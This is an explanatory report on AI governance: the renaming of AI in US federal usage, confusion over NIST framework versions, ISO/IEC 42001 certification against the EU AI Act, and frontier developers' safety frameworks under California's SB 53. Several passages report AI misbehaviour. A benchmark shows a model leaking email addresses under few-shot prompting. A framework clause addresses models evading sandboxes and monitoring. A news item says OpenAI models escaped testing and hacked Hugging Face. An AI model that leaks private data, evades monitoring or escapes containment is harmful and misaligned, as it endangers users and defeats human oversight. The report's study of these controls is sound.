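President Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on 29 September 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes it as an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. The order applies the new term to all the technology that federal law already calls AI, although "superintelligence" usually means a machine far more capable than people.

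The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that agencies must use the new term in future communications and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and other documents keep their wording until someone amends them. Version 1.0 of the framework therefore keeps its title, and the order did not change its content.

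NIST's websites now use both "AI" and "SI". The day after the order, NIST changed the heading of its *Super intelligence* page, which dates from 2017, but kept a link to the "AI Risk Management Framework". The laboratory that runs the framework now has an "SI Program", but the program's contact address still belongs to the "NIST AI RMF Team". NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page offers a draft with "Artificial Intelligence" in its title.

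The revised framework may get a new name and number. Version 1.0 is numbered NIST AI 100-1. In November 2026, NIST released a draft successor to a related document, AI 100-2, and numbered it SP 2400-102. That draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), discusses the security of "SI systems". If NIST treats the framework the same way, a company that searches for "AI 100-1" or "AI RMF" could miss the new edition.

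A court would probably still accept a renamed document as the latest version of the old one, and would probably treat the outdated title in Ohio's statute similarly. The outcome is less certain if the definition changes too. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*), but changing the statutory definition would require an act of Congress.

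The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has already stretched the term a little. Its guide for examiners defines SI by taking the existing legal definition of AI and adding the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology (OCC, 2026). An examiner can tell whether a bank uses a system that makes predictions or recommendations, but would have trouble applying the added words to a particular system.

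### Editions that NIST never published

NIST announced a revision without publishing one, which left vendors free to speculate about it. *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a page published that March, was meant to explain what was changing. It states at the start that NIST had not released version 1.1 as a single document, yet it tells readers that the four functions "remain intact". That is a sensible guess, since the Action Plan didn't mention them, but NIST had not published the new text.

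The audit firm I.S. Partners similarly tells companies that they need to understand the "latest version" for compliance and audit readiness, though it admits that NIST has not released a "NIST AI RMF 2.0". It treats the profiles and technical publications that NIST has added since 2023 as a new stage of the framework. A company may well benefit from these documents, but a customer that writes "latest version" into a contract could mean version 1.0 alone or version 1.0 plus the later documents, and the supplier should ask which.

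The text below the headline is accurate on both pages, so they are less harmful than the hoop.dev page on passwords, which presented a withdrawn rule as mandatory. But a busy buyer could still copy "AI RMF 1.1" from a headline into a questionnaire. Suppliers would then have to explain that this edition doesn't exist, and a careless one might claim to comply with it.

Version numbers can cause confusion even when nobody is trying to sell a new edition. The Secure Controls Framework is a catalogue of controls that companies use to combine requirements from many sources. Its *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026), which maps the catalogue to NIST's framework, has the heading "Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework 1.0 Version 2026.1". "2026.1" is the catalogue's version number, but a reader could easily mistake it for a new edition from NIST.

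Vendors also get the framework's legal status wrong. NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, tells federal agencies and contractors that alignment with the framework is "effectively mandatory" under Biden's executive order. This has been wrong since the order was revoked in January 2025, and it was an exaggeration even before then, because the order took only some of its required practices from the framework and applied them to certain government uses of AI.

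A page titled *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)* correctly reports that no version 1.1 or 2.0 had appeared by spring 2026, but wrongly claims that Colorado, Texas and Virginia all have safe harbours that refer to the framework. Virginia's legislature passed such a bill in 2025, but the governor vetoed it. Colorado's act had not taken effect when the page was written, and its replacement has no such safe harbour. Only Texas has a provision in force, and it names the Generative AI Profile.

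These pages are too few to show how common such mistakes are, but they show how quickly an accurate statement about AI law can become false. A guide that described Colorado's defence correctly in early May 2026 was wrong by the end of the month. Buyers can avoid most of these errors in a few minutes by checking the version number on NIST's site and reading the statute.

### What is known about how organizations use it

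The page that mentions Virginia says that 78% of large enterprises implementing AI cite the framework, and Longterm Wiki gives "40-60% Fortune 500 adoption". Both figures are unsupported because neither source names a survey beside its figure, so readers can't check who answered or what they were asked.

A survey would need to define adoption carefully. A company might say it has adopted the framework because its lawyers mention it in a policy, or because its engineers use it to test every product. Both employers in the example would say they had adopted it. Researchers could ask for the record of one evaluation under the framework's Measure function, much as Gerlitz and colleagues asked German companies for their password policies.

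NIST recognized early on that it needed such evidence. NIST's 2023 slide deck, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, lists "Measurable" among the framework's qualities. But its roadmap lists measuring the framework's effectiveness as work still to do, along with case studies of how organizations use it. NIST planned to use the findings when it revised version 1.0, but the revision now under way began with an instruction from the White House.

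NIST's resource centre also has a page of examples from organizations that use the framework. These can help another company get started, but they are weak evidence of typical practice, because organizations that abandoned the framework or used it as a formality would have little reason to submit an example.

A crosswalk from the Secure Controls Framework shows how NIST's framework could become a checklist. It breaks NIST's text into numbered rows and matches each row to controls in the Secure Controls Framework's catalogue. The first category under Govern, for example, corresponds to several controls, with a score for the strength of each match. A company that already has those controls can avoid doing the same work twice, but it could also use the table to report progress on NIST's framework before anyone has examined a particular AI system. The table doesn't show how many companies do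 this.

Ravit Dotan and colleagues give the most critical account in *Evolving AI Risk Management* (2024), a maturity model based on the framework. They judged that companies lagged far behind the practices NIST recommends and called implementation "sporadic and selective at best". At worst, they wrote, it could become a "misleading veneer of trustworthy processes" that makes harmful practices look legitimate. Their assessment is expert judgement rather than a measurement of a representative sample, and it is now almost three years old.

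Their maturity model is meant to do better. An evaluator uses a questionnaire about an organization's activities to score them on coverage, robustness and diversity of input. Coverage is how much of the relevant work the organization does, robustness is whether it does that work regularly and with proper resources, and diversity of input is whether it listens to different kinds of people, including those the system affects. The second employer would score badly on coverage because it had tested for only one kind of bias.

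Dotan and colleagues warned that their own model could also give false assurance. A company can have well-run processes and still sell a harmful product, and a high score may reassure customers who never see what the evaluator examined. A low score might be more informative, since a company probably can't manage risks it never looks for, but customers are as unlikely to hear about a low score as about a failed audit.

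## ISO/IEC 42001 certificates in AI procurement and under the EU AI Act

NIST does not certify anyone against its AI framework. A company that wants an outside auditor to certify how it manages AI can use ISO/IEC 42001, the international management-system standard that Colorado's 2024 act named alongside NIST's framework. A certificate means an auditor found that the company manages its AI work as the standard requires, not that a particular AI system is accurate, fair or safe.

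Customers usually care more about the AI system they are buying than about the supplier's management system, which is what ISO/IEC 42001 certifies. European customers also need to know whether the AI system is legal. The certificate is only indirect evidence that the AI system works well, and it doesn't establish that the AI system complies with the EU's AI Act.

### What the auditor examines

A company first chooses the scope of its certification, which may be the whole organization, one office or a single product line. The scope can also cover AI that the company uses rather than sells, since certification is open to organizations that "provide, develop or use AI systems" (IEC, 2025). A bank that buys all its AI from other firms can hold the same kind of certificate as the firms that built it.

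Within the scope, the company sets a policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people, and audits its own work. An annex to the standard lists 38 controls on subjects such as data quality and testing. The company decides which ones it needs and records its reasons in a statement of applicability.

The auditor reads these documents, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether the company does what it has written down. The auditor may look at the results of the company's own tests but doesn't normally repeat them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year.

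### A certified company with an untested product

Suppose a small European company sells an AI program that answers questions for online shops. In March it gets an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate whose scope is "design and development of AI products". The auditor samples the records for the shop program, the only product on sale, and finds a risk assessment, test results and a signed release.

In June the company launches a second program, which helps city housing offices decide who qualifies for rent support. It reads applicants' files, including their email addresses, and answers questions from the public. In September a city that is buying the program asks for proof of good AI management and receives a valid certificate whose scope includes it. Nobody has lied, but no auditor has reviewed the new program or even its paperwork. The next surveillance audit is six months away, and the auditor may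 sample the shop program again.

Even if the auditor picks the housing program, its behaviour may remain untested by anyone outside the company. The company's procedure requires a privacy test before each release, so an employee asked the program 200 times for an applicant's email address. It refused every time, and the employee recorded a leak rate of 0%. The auditor can confirm that the test took place and that a manager approved the result. But the test covered only direct requests, and a member of the public might try a less obvious way to get the address.

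Public benchmark results suggest how much the choice of test can matter. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) uses results for GPT-4-0314, an OpenAI model from 2023. Testers put email addresses into the conversation and tried to get the model to reveal them. It revealed none when they simply asked, but it revealed the address in 51% of trials when they first showed it one example of a model giving such information away, and in 84% when they showed it three.

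The three results average 45%, but Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that an average would hide that the model's refusals failed under light pressure, which is what the customer most needs to know. They instead grade a system by its worst result, and this one got an E, the lowest grade. An auditor at the imaginary company would have seen a properly approved record of 0%.

The three work for Eticas, which sells AI audits, and they describe their grade boundaries as a first attempt. Newer models may also resist this trick better, but the example depends only on a company being able to follow its own procedure faithfully and still choose a test that is too easy.

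### Requirements for certifiers

ISO/IEC (2025) published the first edition of ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025. This standard is for organizations that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and it adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers the certification of all kinds of management systems. Certifiers that follow ISO/IEC 42006 can show that they audit companies competently, consistently and reliably.

Much of the concern is about certifiers' competence. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that this is a new market in which certifiers' staff need specific skills. (This BSI is the British Standards Institution, not the German office that dropped password expiry.) *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), from the Estonian standards body EVS, says AI creates particular challenges in ethics, data quality, risk and transparency. An experienced information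 security auditor will know how to sample records, but may not notice that a company tested its AI system on people quite unlike its real users.

ISO/IEC 42006, which sets rules for bodies that certify organizations against ISO/IEC 42001, appeared 19 months after that standard. Until then, certifiers had the general certification rules and at best a draft of the new ones. A certificate issued in early 2024 can remain valid until early 2027, so a buyer may want to know when the audit took place as well as when the certificate expires.

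Better auditors should reduce the risk of boilerplate conclusions like those alleged in Delve's SOC 2 reports. In the housing example, a competent auditor might object that the privacy test was too easy, and a very good one probably would. But under ISO/IEC 42006, the auditor is still auditing a management system, not independently testing the program.

### The presumption of conformity

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. The requirements are broad, so the Act relies on harmonised standards to specify them in technical detail.

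The European Commission requests these standards from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organizations. It then reviews each finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A system that complies with a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof, so the authorities must show that the system doesn't conform. A provider can meet the law in another way, but it then has to show that its system meets the requirements.

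Ohio's cybersecurity safe harbour lists frameworks that others wrote for their own purposes. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, the European Commission checks whether a standard fits the law before anyone gets a legal benefit from following it. That check should catch a framework that sets no minimum.

The Commission has not cited ISO/IEC 42001, so neither following the standard nor holding a certificate creates a presumption of conformity with the Act. A company can still show its certificate to a regulator as evidence that it took AI risks seriously, but it can't treat the certificate as a substitute for meeting the Act's requirements.

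### Why the Commission wanted a different standard

Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The European Commission states in its FAQ that ISO/IEC 42001's "goals and definitions are not aligned" with this requirement, though the standard might seem to meet it. The Commission gives this misalignment as its reason for requesting a new standard.

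*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 paper from the Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), explains the problem in more detail. It says that international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organization using AI, while the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. The company selling the housing program might reasonably conclude that a few wrong refusals pose little risk to its business, even if they are serious for the families who lose their rent support.

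ISO/IEC 42001 does require a company to assess how its AI systems could affect people, so this contrast is easy to exaggerate. The JRC's other, stronger objection is that existing international standards are mainly about organizations, while the Act needs standards that follow each product from the first idea to its use by customers. The JRC still found some clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 worth reusing. Its earlier report, *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act*, had similarly found that the international standards then under consideration covered part of what the Act requires.

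In a webinar in July 2026, the British BSI (2026) compared ISO/IEC 42001 with Article 17 item by item.

| What Article 17 requires | What ISO/IEC 42001 offers, according to BSI |
|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the Act | Nothing |
| Design, verification and validation of each AI system | Requirements for processes, with controls the company selects |
| Procedures for managing data | Controls the company selects |
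| Monitoring of the system after sale | Evaluation of the organization's performance |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Nothing |
| Communication with authorities | Nothing |

"Nothing" is slightly too strong for the incidents row, because the standard's annex includes a control on informing users about incidents. The Act imposes a different duty, which is to report serious incidents to the authorities. The monitoring row shows the same mismatch. The housing company could evaluate its organization by counting how many staff finished their training and still not know how often its program turns away families who qualify.

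BSI sells services connected with both standards, so it gains if companies decide they need a second one. But its comparison agrees with the Commission and the JRC, and presents the new standard as an addition to ISO/IEC 42001 rather than a replacement.

### EN 18286 and the postponed deadlines

The new standard is EN 18286, called prEN 18286 in draft. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026 and describes it as the first standard supporting the AI Act. The standard covers quality management for organizations that provide AI systems in any sector. Digital Policy Alert, a regulation tracker, dates its adoption to 12 July and the Commission's citation of it in the Official Journal to 14 October.

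European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested the standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The JRC had warned in 2024 that the committees were struggling to agree even on what some of the standards should cover.

The EU responded by postponing the rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026, says that the delayed standards and slow preparations by national governments made compliance more burdensome than expected. The requirements for most high-risk uses, such as hiring and public benefits, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Those for AI built into regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

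Colorado had quickly written NIST's framework into law. The EU avoided relying on an unsuitable standard, but people applying for jobs or benefits must wait sixteen months longer for the Act's protection. A supplier that advertises compliance with the Act's requirements for these applications in December 2026 is describing preparation for rules that don't yet apply. A three-year ISO/IEC 42001 certificate issued today would still be valid when those rules take effect.

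EN 18286 covers only part of what a provider needs. As of 21 October 2026, the other standards the Commission had requested were still in development, according to European Parliament Research. They cover subjects such as risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. A company with a good quality management system could therefore still lack a harmonised standard for deciding how accurate its program should be. For general-purpose AI models, the Commission has not requested standards and points developers to a code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

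The Act's text, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, gives high-risk systems a presumption of conformity with the requirements in Section 2 of the relevant chapter, but Article 17 is in Section 3. On a strict reading of the 2024 text, a quality management standard might therefore create no presumption of conformity with Article 17. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Leon Smith wrote that the draft standard would "hopefully" create one. Regulators will probably accept the standard, since the Commission requested it for this purpose and then cited it, but a provider facing a lawsuit might want more certainty.

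Companies that already have ISO/IEC 42001 certificates won't have to start again. The draft of EN 18286 included a crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001, and the law firm CMS concluded that most organizations could "adapt rather than rebuild". They will still have new work to do on the requirements with no match in ISO/IEC 42001, but a company in a hurry may be tempted to look mainly at those that match.

### What public buyers ask for and can check

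Governments were using checklists to buy AI before any of these certificates existed. For *AI Procurement Checklists*, Zick, Kortz and colleagues (2024) spoke to officials in Brazil, Singapore and Canada, where buyers had tried risk categories, required disclosures and assessments. They found a lack of expertise and problems with the risk categories and transparency, and warned that such procedures could become performative. The lack of expertise is especially relevant to certificates, because an official who can't judge a supplier's answer about bias can still record that the supplier gave one, and a certificate makes that easier.

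For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities and found that the cities often acquired AI outside the conventional procurement process. A certificate requirement in a city's formal tenders would not cover that AI. For example, the housing office might switch on a new AI feature in software it bought years ago, and no one would think to ask the supplier for a certificate.

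Both studies rely on interviews, so they show how procurement can fail but not how often. Neither was designed to evaluate ISO/IEC 42001, but their findings suggest that a city needs someone who knows what to ask and a way to notice AI that it didn't formally buy.

A buyer can check a certificate's scope, its dates and whether an accreditation body has approved the certifier. It can also ask for the statement of applicability and the test records of the product it wants. The city in the example would have learned from these checks that the auditor had never looked at the housing program and that the privacy test consisted only of polite requests. To find out how often the program makes wrong decisions, the city would still have had to test it on real or realistic applications.

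Hiring someone to examine the system itself is possible but harder to organize. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) note that ISO/IEC 42001 and similar guidance are meant mainly for organizations' internal use, and they present an assessment designed for outsiders. The assessor interviews a range of people, from managers to those the system affects, examines data and test results, and rates both how the organization built the system and how well it performs. The researchers tried this on a large company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and also interviewed six experts. They found early signs that the assessment could identify problems specific to each system. However, two trials run by the method's own designers are limited evidence, and a small city might struggle to pay for such an assessment.

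Buyers who do commission tests may have trouble comparing them. Galdon Clavell and colleagues cite a count of at least 74 competing lists of AI risks and complain that clients can't tell how much an audit covered. Eticas offers its own list as the remedy, which may add another to that count.

### The case for certification

ISO/IEC 42001 is still useful. A company that applies it properly has to name someone responsible for each AI system, consider whom the system could harm, and keep records. If the housing program starts rejecting families who qualify, the company will know who approved the release and what they tested, which should make the fault easier to find. Without those records, it may have to reconstruct events from old emails.

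ISO/IEC 42001 certification also involves an outside audit, which the AI Act often won't require. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including public benefits, the provider assesses its own compliance. An outside auditor may at least notice that the company never ran a test it claims to run.

Small buyers probably gain the most from ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. A town with no data scientists can't test a program properly and may not be able to pay anyone else to do it. If two suppliers seem equally good, the town can reasonably prefer the one whose management an accredited certifier has examined. How much it should rely on the certificate depends on how many bad suppliers fail the audit.

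The case would be much stronger with evidence that certified companies' AI systems fail less often. Probably no one has measured this yet, since the standard is only three years old. Kim and colleagues rely on the widely accepted premise that good processes lead to better systems, but they don't claim to have shown it, and they think doing so would take long-term studies across several fields. A simple comparison of certified and uncertified companies could mislead, because well-run companies may be more likely to apply. Researchers would learn more by following the same companies from before certification until several years after, and counting failures in the systems they sell, including systems no auditor sampled.

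## AI developers' own safety frameworks once they become binding

An AI developer writes a frontier safety framework for itself, whereas NIST and the international standards bodies don't sell the AI systems that their documents cover. If the developer later can't meet a requirement, it can reinterpret or rewrite the text. For several years, doing so risked little more than its reputation, but California and the European Union have now attached legal consequences to such frameworks.

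### Thresholds, tests and safeguards

In a frontier safety framework, a developer names dangerous capabilities, explains how it will test for them, and lists the safeguards it will need once a model has them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before it releases the model. It has not yet worked out safeguards for Critical, and promises to halt further development if a model reaches that threshold until it has.

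The coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, is an example of how the tests inform a decision. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three sets of cybersecurity tests. In one, the model had to attack a simulated network, and it succeeded at least once in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor. It also passed the thresholds on the other two sets. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model's capability was High, but treated it as High because it couldn't rule this out.

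A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews such results and recommends what to do. The company's top leadership can accept or reject the recommendation without approval from anyone outside the company, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

### From the Seoul commitments to law

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which no regulator could enforce. They promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and to set out the levels of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those levels.

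Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, counted 12 companies with a published framework as of May 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, also report 12, but they counted companies that published or updated a framework during 2025.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), explains that the law lets companies design their own risk management because they hold most of the technical expertise, and that it gives public bodies ways to check what the companies claim.

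The EU binds developers to their frameworks less directly. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives them a way to show that they do. Signing the code is optional, but a company that signs it and then ignores its own framework weakens its evidence that it complies with the Act.

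| Duty | SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the framework | Comply with the framework as published | Implement the framework |
| Review it | At least once a year | At least every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to doubt that it is adequate or that staff follow it |
| Explain changes | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change | Record what changed and why, with a version number and date, and give the update to the EU's AI Office |
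| Publish it | In full, apart from redactions for reasons such as security and trade secrets | In summary, where that helps to manage the risks |

In the California Legislature's text, a 30-day deadline starts when a company changes its own framework. The National Law Review summarizes the text as requiring a framework to be "updated within 30 days of any material change". A compliance officer could misread this summary as requiring the company to rewrite its framework within a month whenever its models or their risks change.

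Under California's SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). The law also forbids materially misleading statements about compliance, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. But it leaves the level of protection almost entirely to the developer, so one that promises little has few commitments it could be penalized for breaking.

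### The clause about misaligned models

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI within days of GPT-5.3-Codex's release of breaking California's SB 53. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the group argued the model's High rating in cybersecurity required safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI had not put in place. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, for instance by deceiving its users or sabotaging research. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied.

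One requirement for a High model in the framework's table is "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", which OpenAI limits to "large-scale internal deployment". According to the next column, a model that could get around OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring might stop the company from managing every other risk if it also had a "Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy means carrying out a long series of actions without human direction, enough for something like a serious cyberattack.

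The clause covers use inside OpenAI, not release to the public, so the dispute is about whether OpenAI's own staff could use the model on a large scale without these safeguards.

The Midas Project interprets the requirement as applying to any model rated High in cybersecurity, while OpenAI interprets it as applying only if the model also has long-range autonomy. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous and that it would clarify the intended meaning in future versions.

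The wording favours The Midas Project's reading. The requirement already has one condition, large-scale internal deployment, so OpenAI could have added autonomy as another. OpenAI's framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments the company might use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are good enough. That suggests showing limited autonomy was a way to help meet the requirement, rather than a reason to skip it.

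OpenAI's reading also makes the clause partly redundant. The long-range autonomy row in a separate table calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High or Critical in any of the three areas. If that row applies only to autonomous models, it already covers an autonomous model rated High in cybersecurity. If it applies to all High models, OpenAI's position is weaker still. In April 2025, the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described cybersecurity as "the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment", which is close to The Midas Project's reading, but the remark is too brief to be strong evidence.

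OpenAI's best argument is that safeguards exist to prevent harm, and its procedure for choosing them starts from the plausible ways a risk could lead to harm. If the risk arises only when a model is also autonomous, safeguards against it would have nothing to prevent in a model without autonomy. A company's policy is also not a statute, so repetition in it may not be meaningful.

### Whether the model was autonomous

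Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the company needed good grounds for believing that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown this autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts agreed. Testing by Irregular, an outside security company, gave some support to this view, as the model completed none of its realistic multi-stage attacks.

However, testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw that the model was still making new findings after tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI also thought its simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". It admitted that it had no robust test for the capability and no settled threshold.

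OpenAI therefore handled two uncertain capabilities differently. It assumed the model was High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, but on autonomy it accepted a lack of evidence as sufficient. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it would probably have needed the misalignment safeguards on either reading.

OpenAI had some protection from monitoring its staff's use of Codex models, which it had done for five months. It took the results as a sign that the model was unlikely to misbehave. But the monitoring took place after the fact, and OpenAI acknowledged that it would not be adequate for a formal report on the safety of internal deployment.

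The Midas Project has the better reading of the text, and OpenAI probably didn't do what the text required, but that doesn't settle whether it broke the law. A court might give weight to OpenAI's account of what it meant, and OpenAI published that account the day it released the model, which makes it harder to argue that it misled anyone. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that OpenAI neither admitted a lapse nor updated its plan before the release. The state attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

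*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's models had escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is close to the danger that a clause from 2025 describes, a model getting past the controls meant to contain it, but it can't settle how to read that clause. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 didn't cover the incident. One likely reason is that the law counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it.

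### Legal duties in a separate document

OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026, less than four months after the dispute began. The new framework is now OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the EU code. OpenAI (2026) said it shows how the company's practices fit legal requirements, while the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of the company's approach. The Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond what the law requires.

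Anthropic had made a similar split in December 2025, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. A company might reasonably do this because the law has its own definitions and because researchers may want to try a stricter rule without making every mistake a violation. But the split also lets a company keep its most specific promises out of the document that a regulator can enforce.

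| | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Areas covered | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; manipulation; loss of control |
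| Safeguards for a model that can automate cyberattacks | Security controls, protection against misuse before release, and protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use | "Appropriate" measures that reduce risk to acceptable levels |
| When OpenAI holds back | It halts development at Critical until it has specified safeguards | It does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels |

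The comparison gives mixed evidence on whether legal liability makes promises vaguer. The legal document covers more kinds of risk and much smaller disasters. It includes manipulation, although OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. But its promises about safeguards are looser. The disputed clause in the Preparedness Framework names a safeguard and when to use it, while the legal document relies on the word "appropriate". To enforce that, a regulator would first have to prove what was appropriate.

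OpenAI also describes its approach as "informed by" ISO 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Outsiders can't test that claim, because a company could truthfully make it after reading both documents and adopting nothing from them.

Two documents from one company are weak evidence, and OpenAI had to write the new one to suit EU rules as well as California's. Researchers could get better evidence by comparing how developers just above and just below SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold reworded their frameworks after the law passed, though there may be too few developers in either group to show a clear difference.

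Liability may also discourage developers from being honest about small failures. When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, it reported that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late and that some of its tests might have underestimated what its models could do. These admissions had few consequences for the company at the time. A lawyer might advise against publishing them today if each could count as a violation of a binding framework.

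### Anthropic's rewrite of its policy

Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. Version 2.2 (2025) still described the policy as a "public commitment" that Anthropic would neither train nor release a model able to cause a catastrophe until it had measures to keep the risks acceptable. But a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent measures.

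Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Some of the strictest safeguards are now in the second group. In return, Anthropic promises to publish a roadmap of its safety goals and regular Risk Reports, with some redactions. In the policy itself, the company also says it aims to have credible outside experts review these reports.

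Anthropic says the rewrite reflects more than two years of experience. Nobody in 2023 knew exactly which capabilities would matter or how to test for them, so an unchanged policy would now contain many bad guesses. Anthropic also argues that a company can't achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. If a careful developer stops while others continue, less careful companies may still build equally capable models.

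*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reserves judgement on whether the rewrite will do more good than harm, because that depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. GovAI's researchers think being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company won't follow. They value the new reports but note that these still rely largely on self-reporting. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return.

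Changing a safety policy because of new evidence should be judged separately from changing it because of competition. NIST dropped password expiry because research showed it did less good than people thought. If Anthropic learned that a test was misleading or a safeguard didn't work, changing the policy would be the same kind of improvement. Competition only makes a safeguard more expensive for the company that adopts it, which doesn't show that the safeguard is unnecessary. A safety pledge is valuable mainly if the company keeps it when doing so becomes expensive.

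The competition argument could still be correct, since an unsafe model from a rival is no better than one from Anthropic. But the company making the argument gains commercially if people accept it, so outsiders have reason to ask for more evidence than they would from NIST. OpenAI also set out in advance when it may lower a safeguard because a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without one. It must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Critics can check OpenAI's actions against these conditions, but the conditions don't remove the conflict of interest.

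SB 53 would not have prevented a rewrite like Anthropic's even if the Responsible Scaling Policy had been the company's binding framework. The law penalizes a company for breaking its framework but lets it change the text if it publishes a justification. A developer that expects to miss a commitment can therefore avoid a violation by deleting the commitment first. The justification has some value because journalists and customers can read it, but the law gives nobody the power to reject a poor one.

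### A threshold that counts expectations

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI speeding up AI research, which is met if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it. In an amended filing for its planned share sale on 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

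Five days earlier, the independent evaluator METR had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR, which had access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

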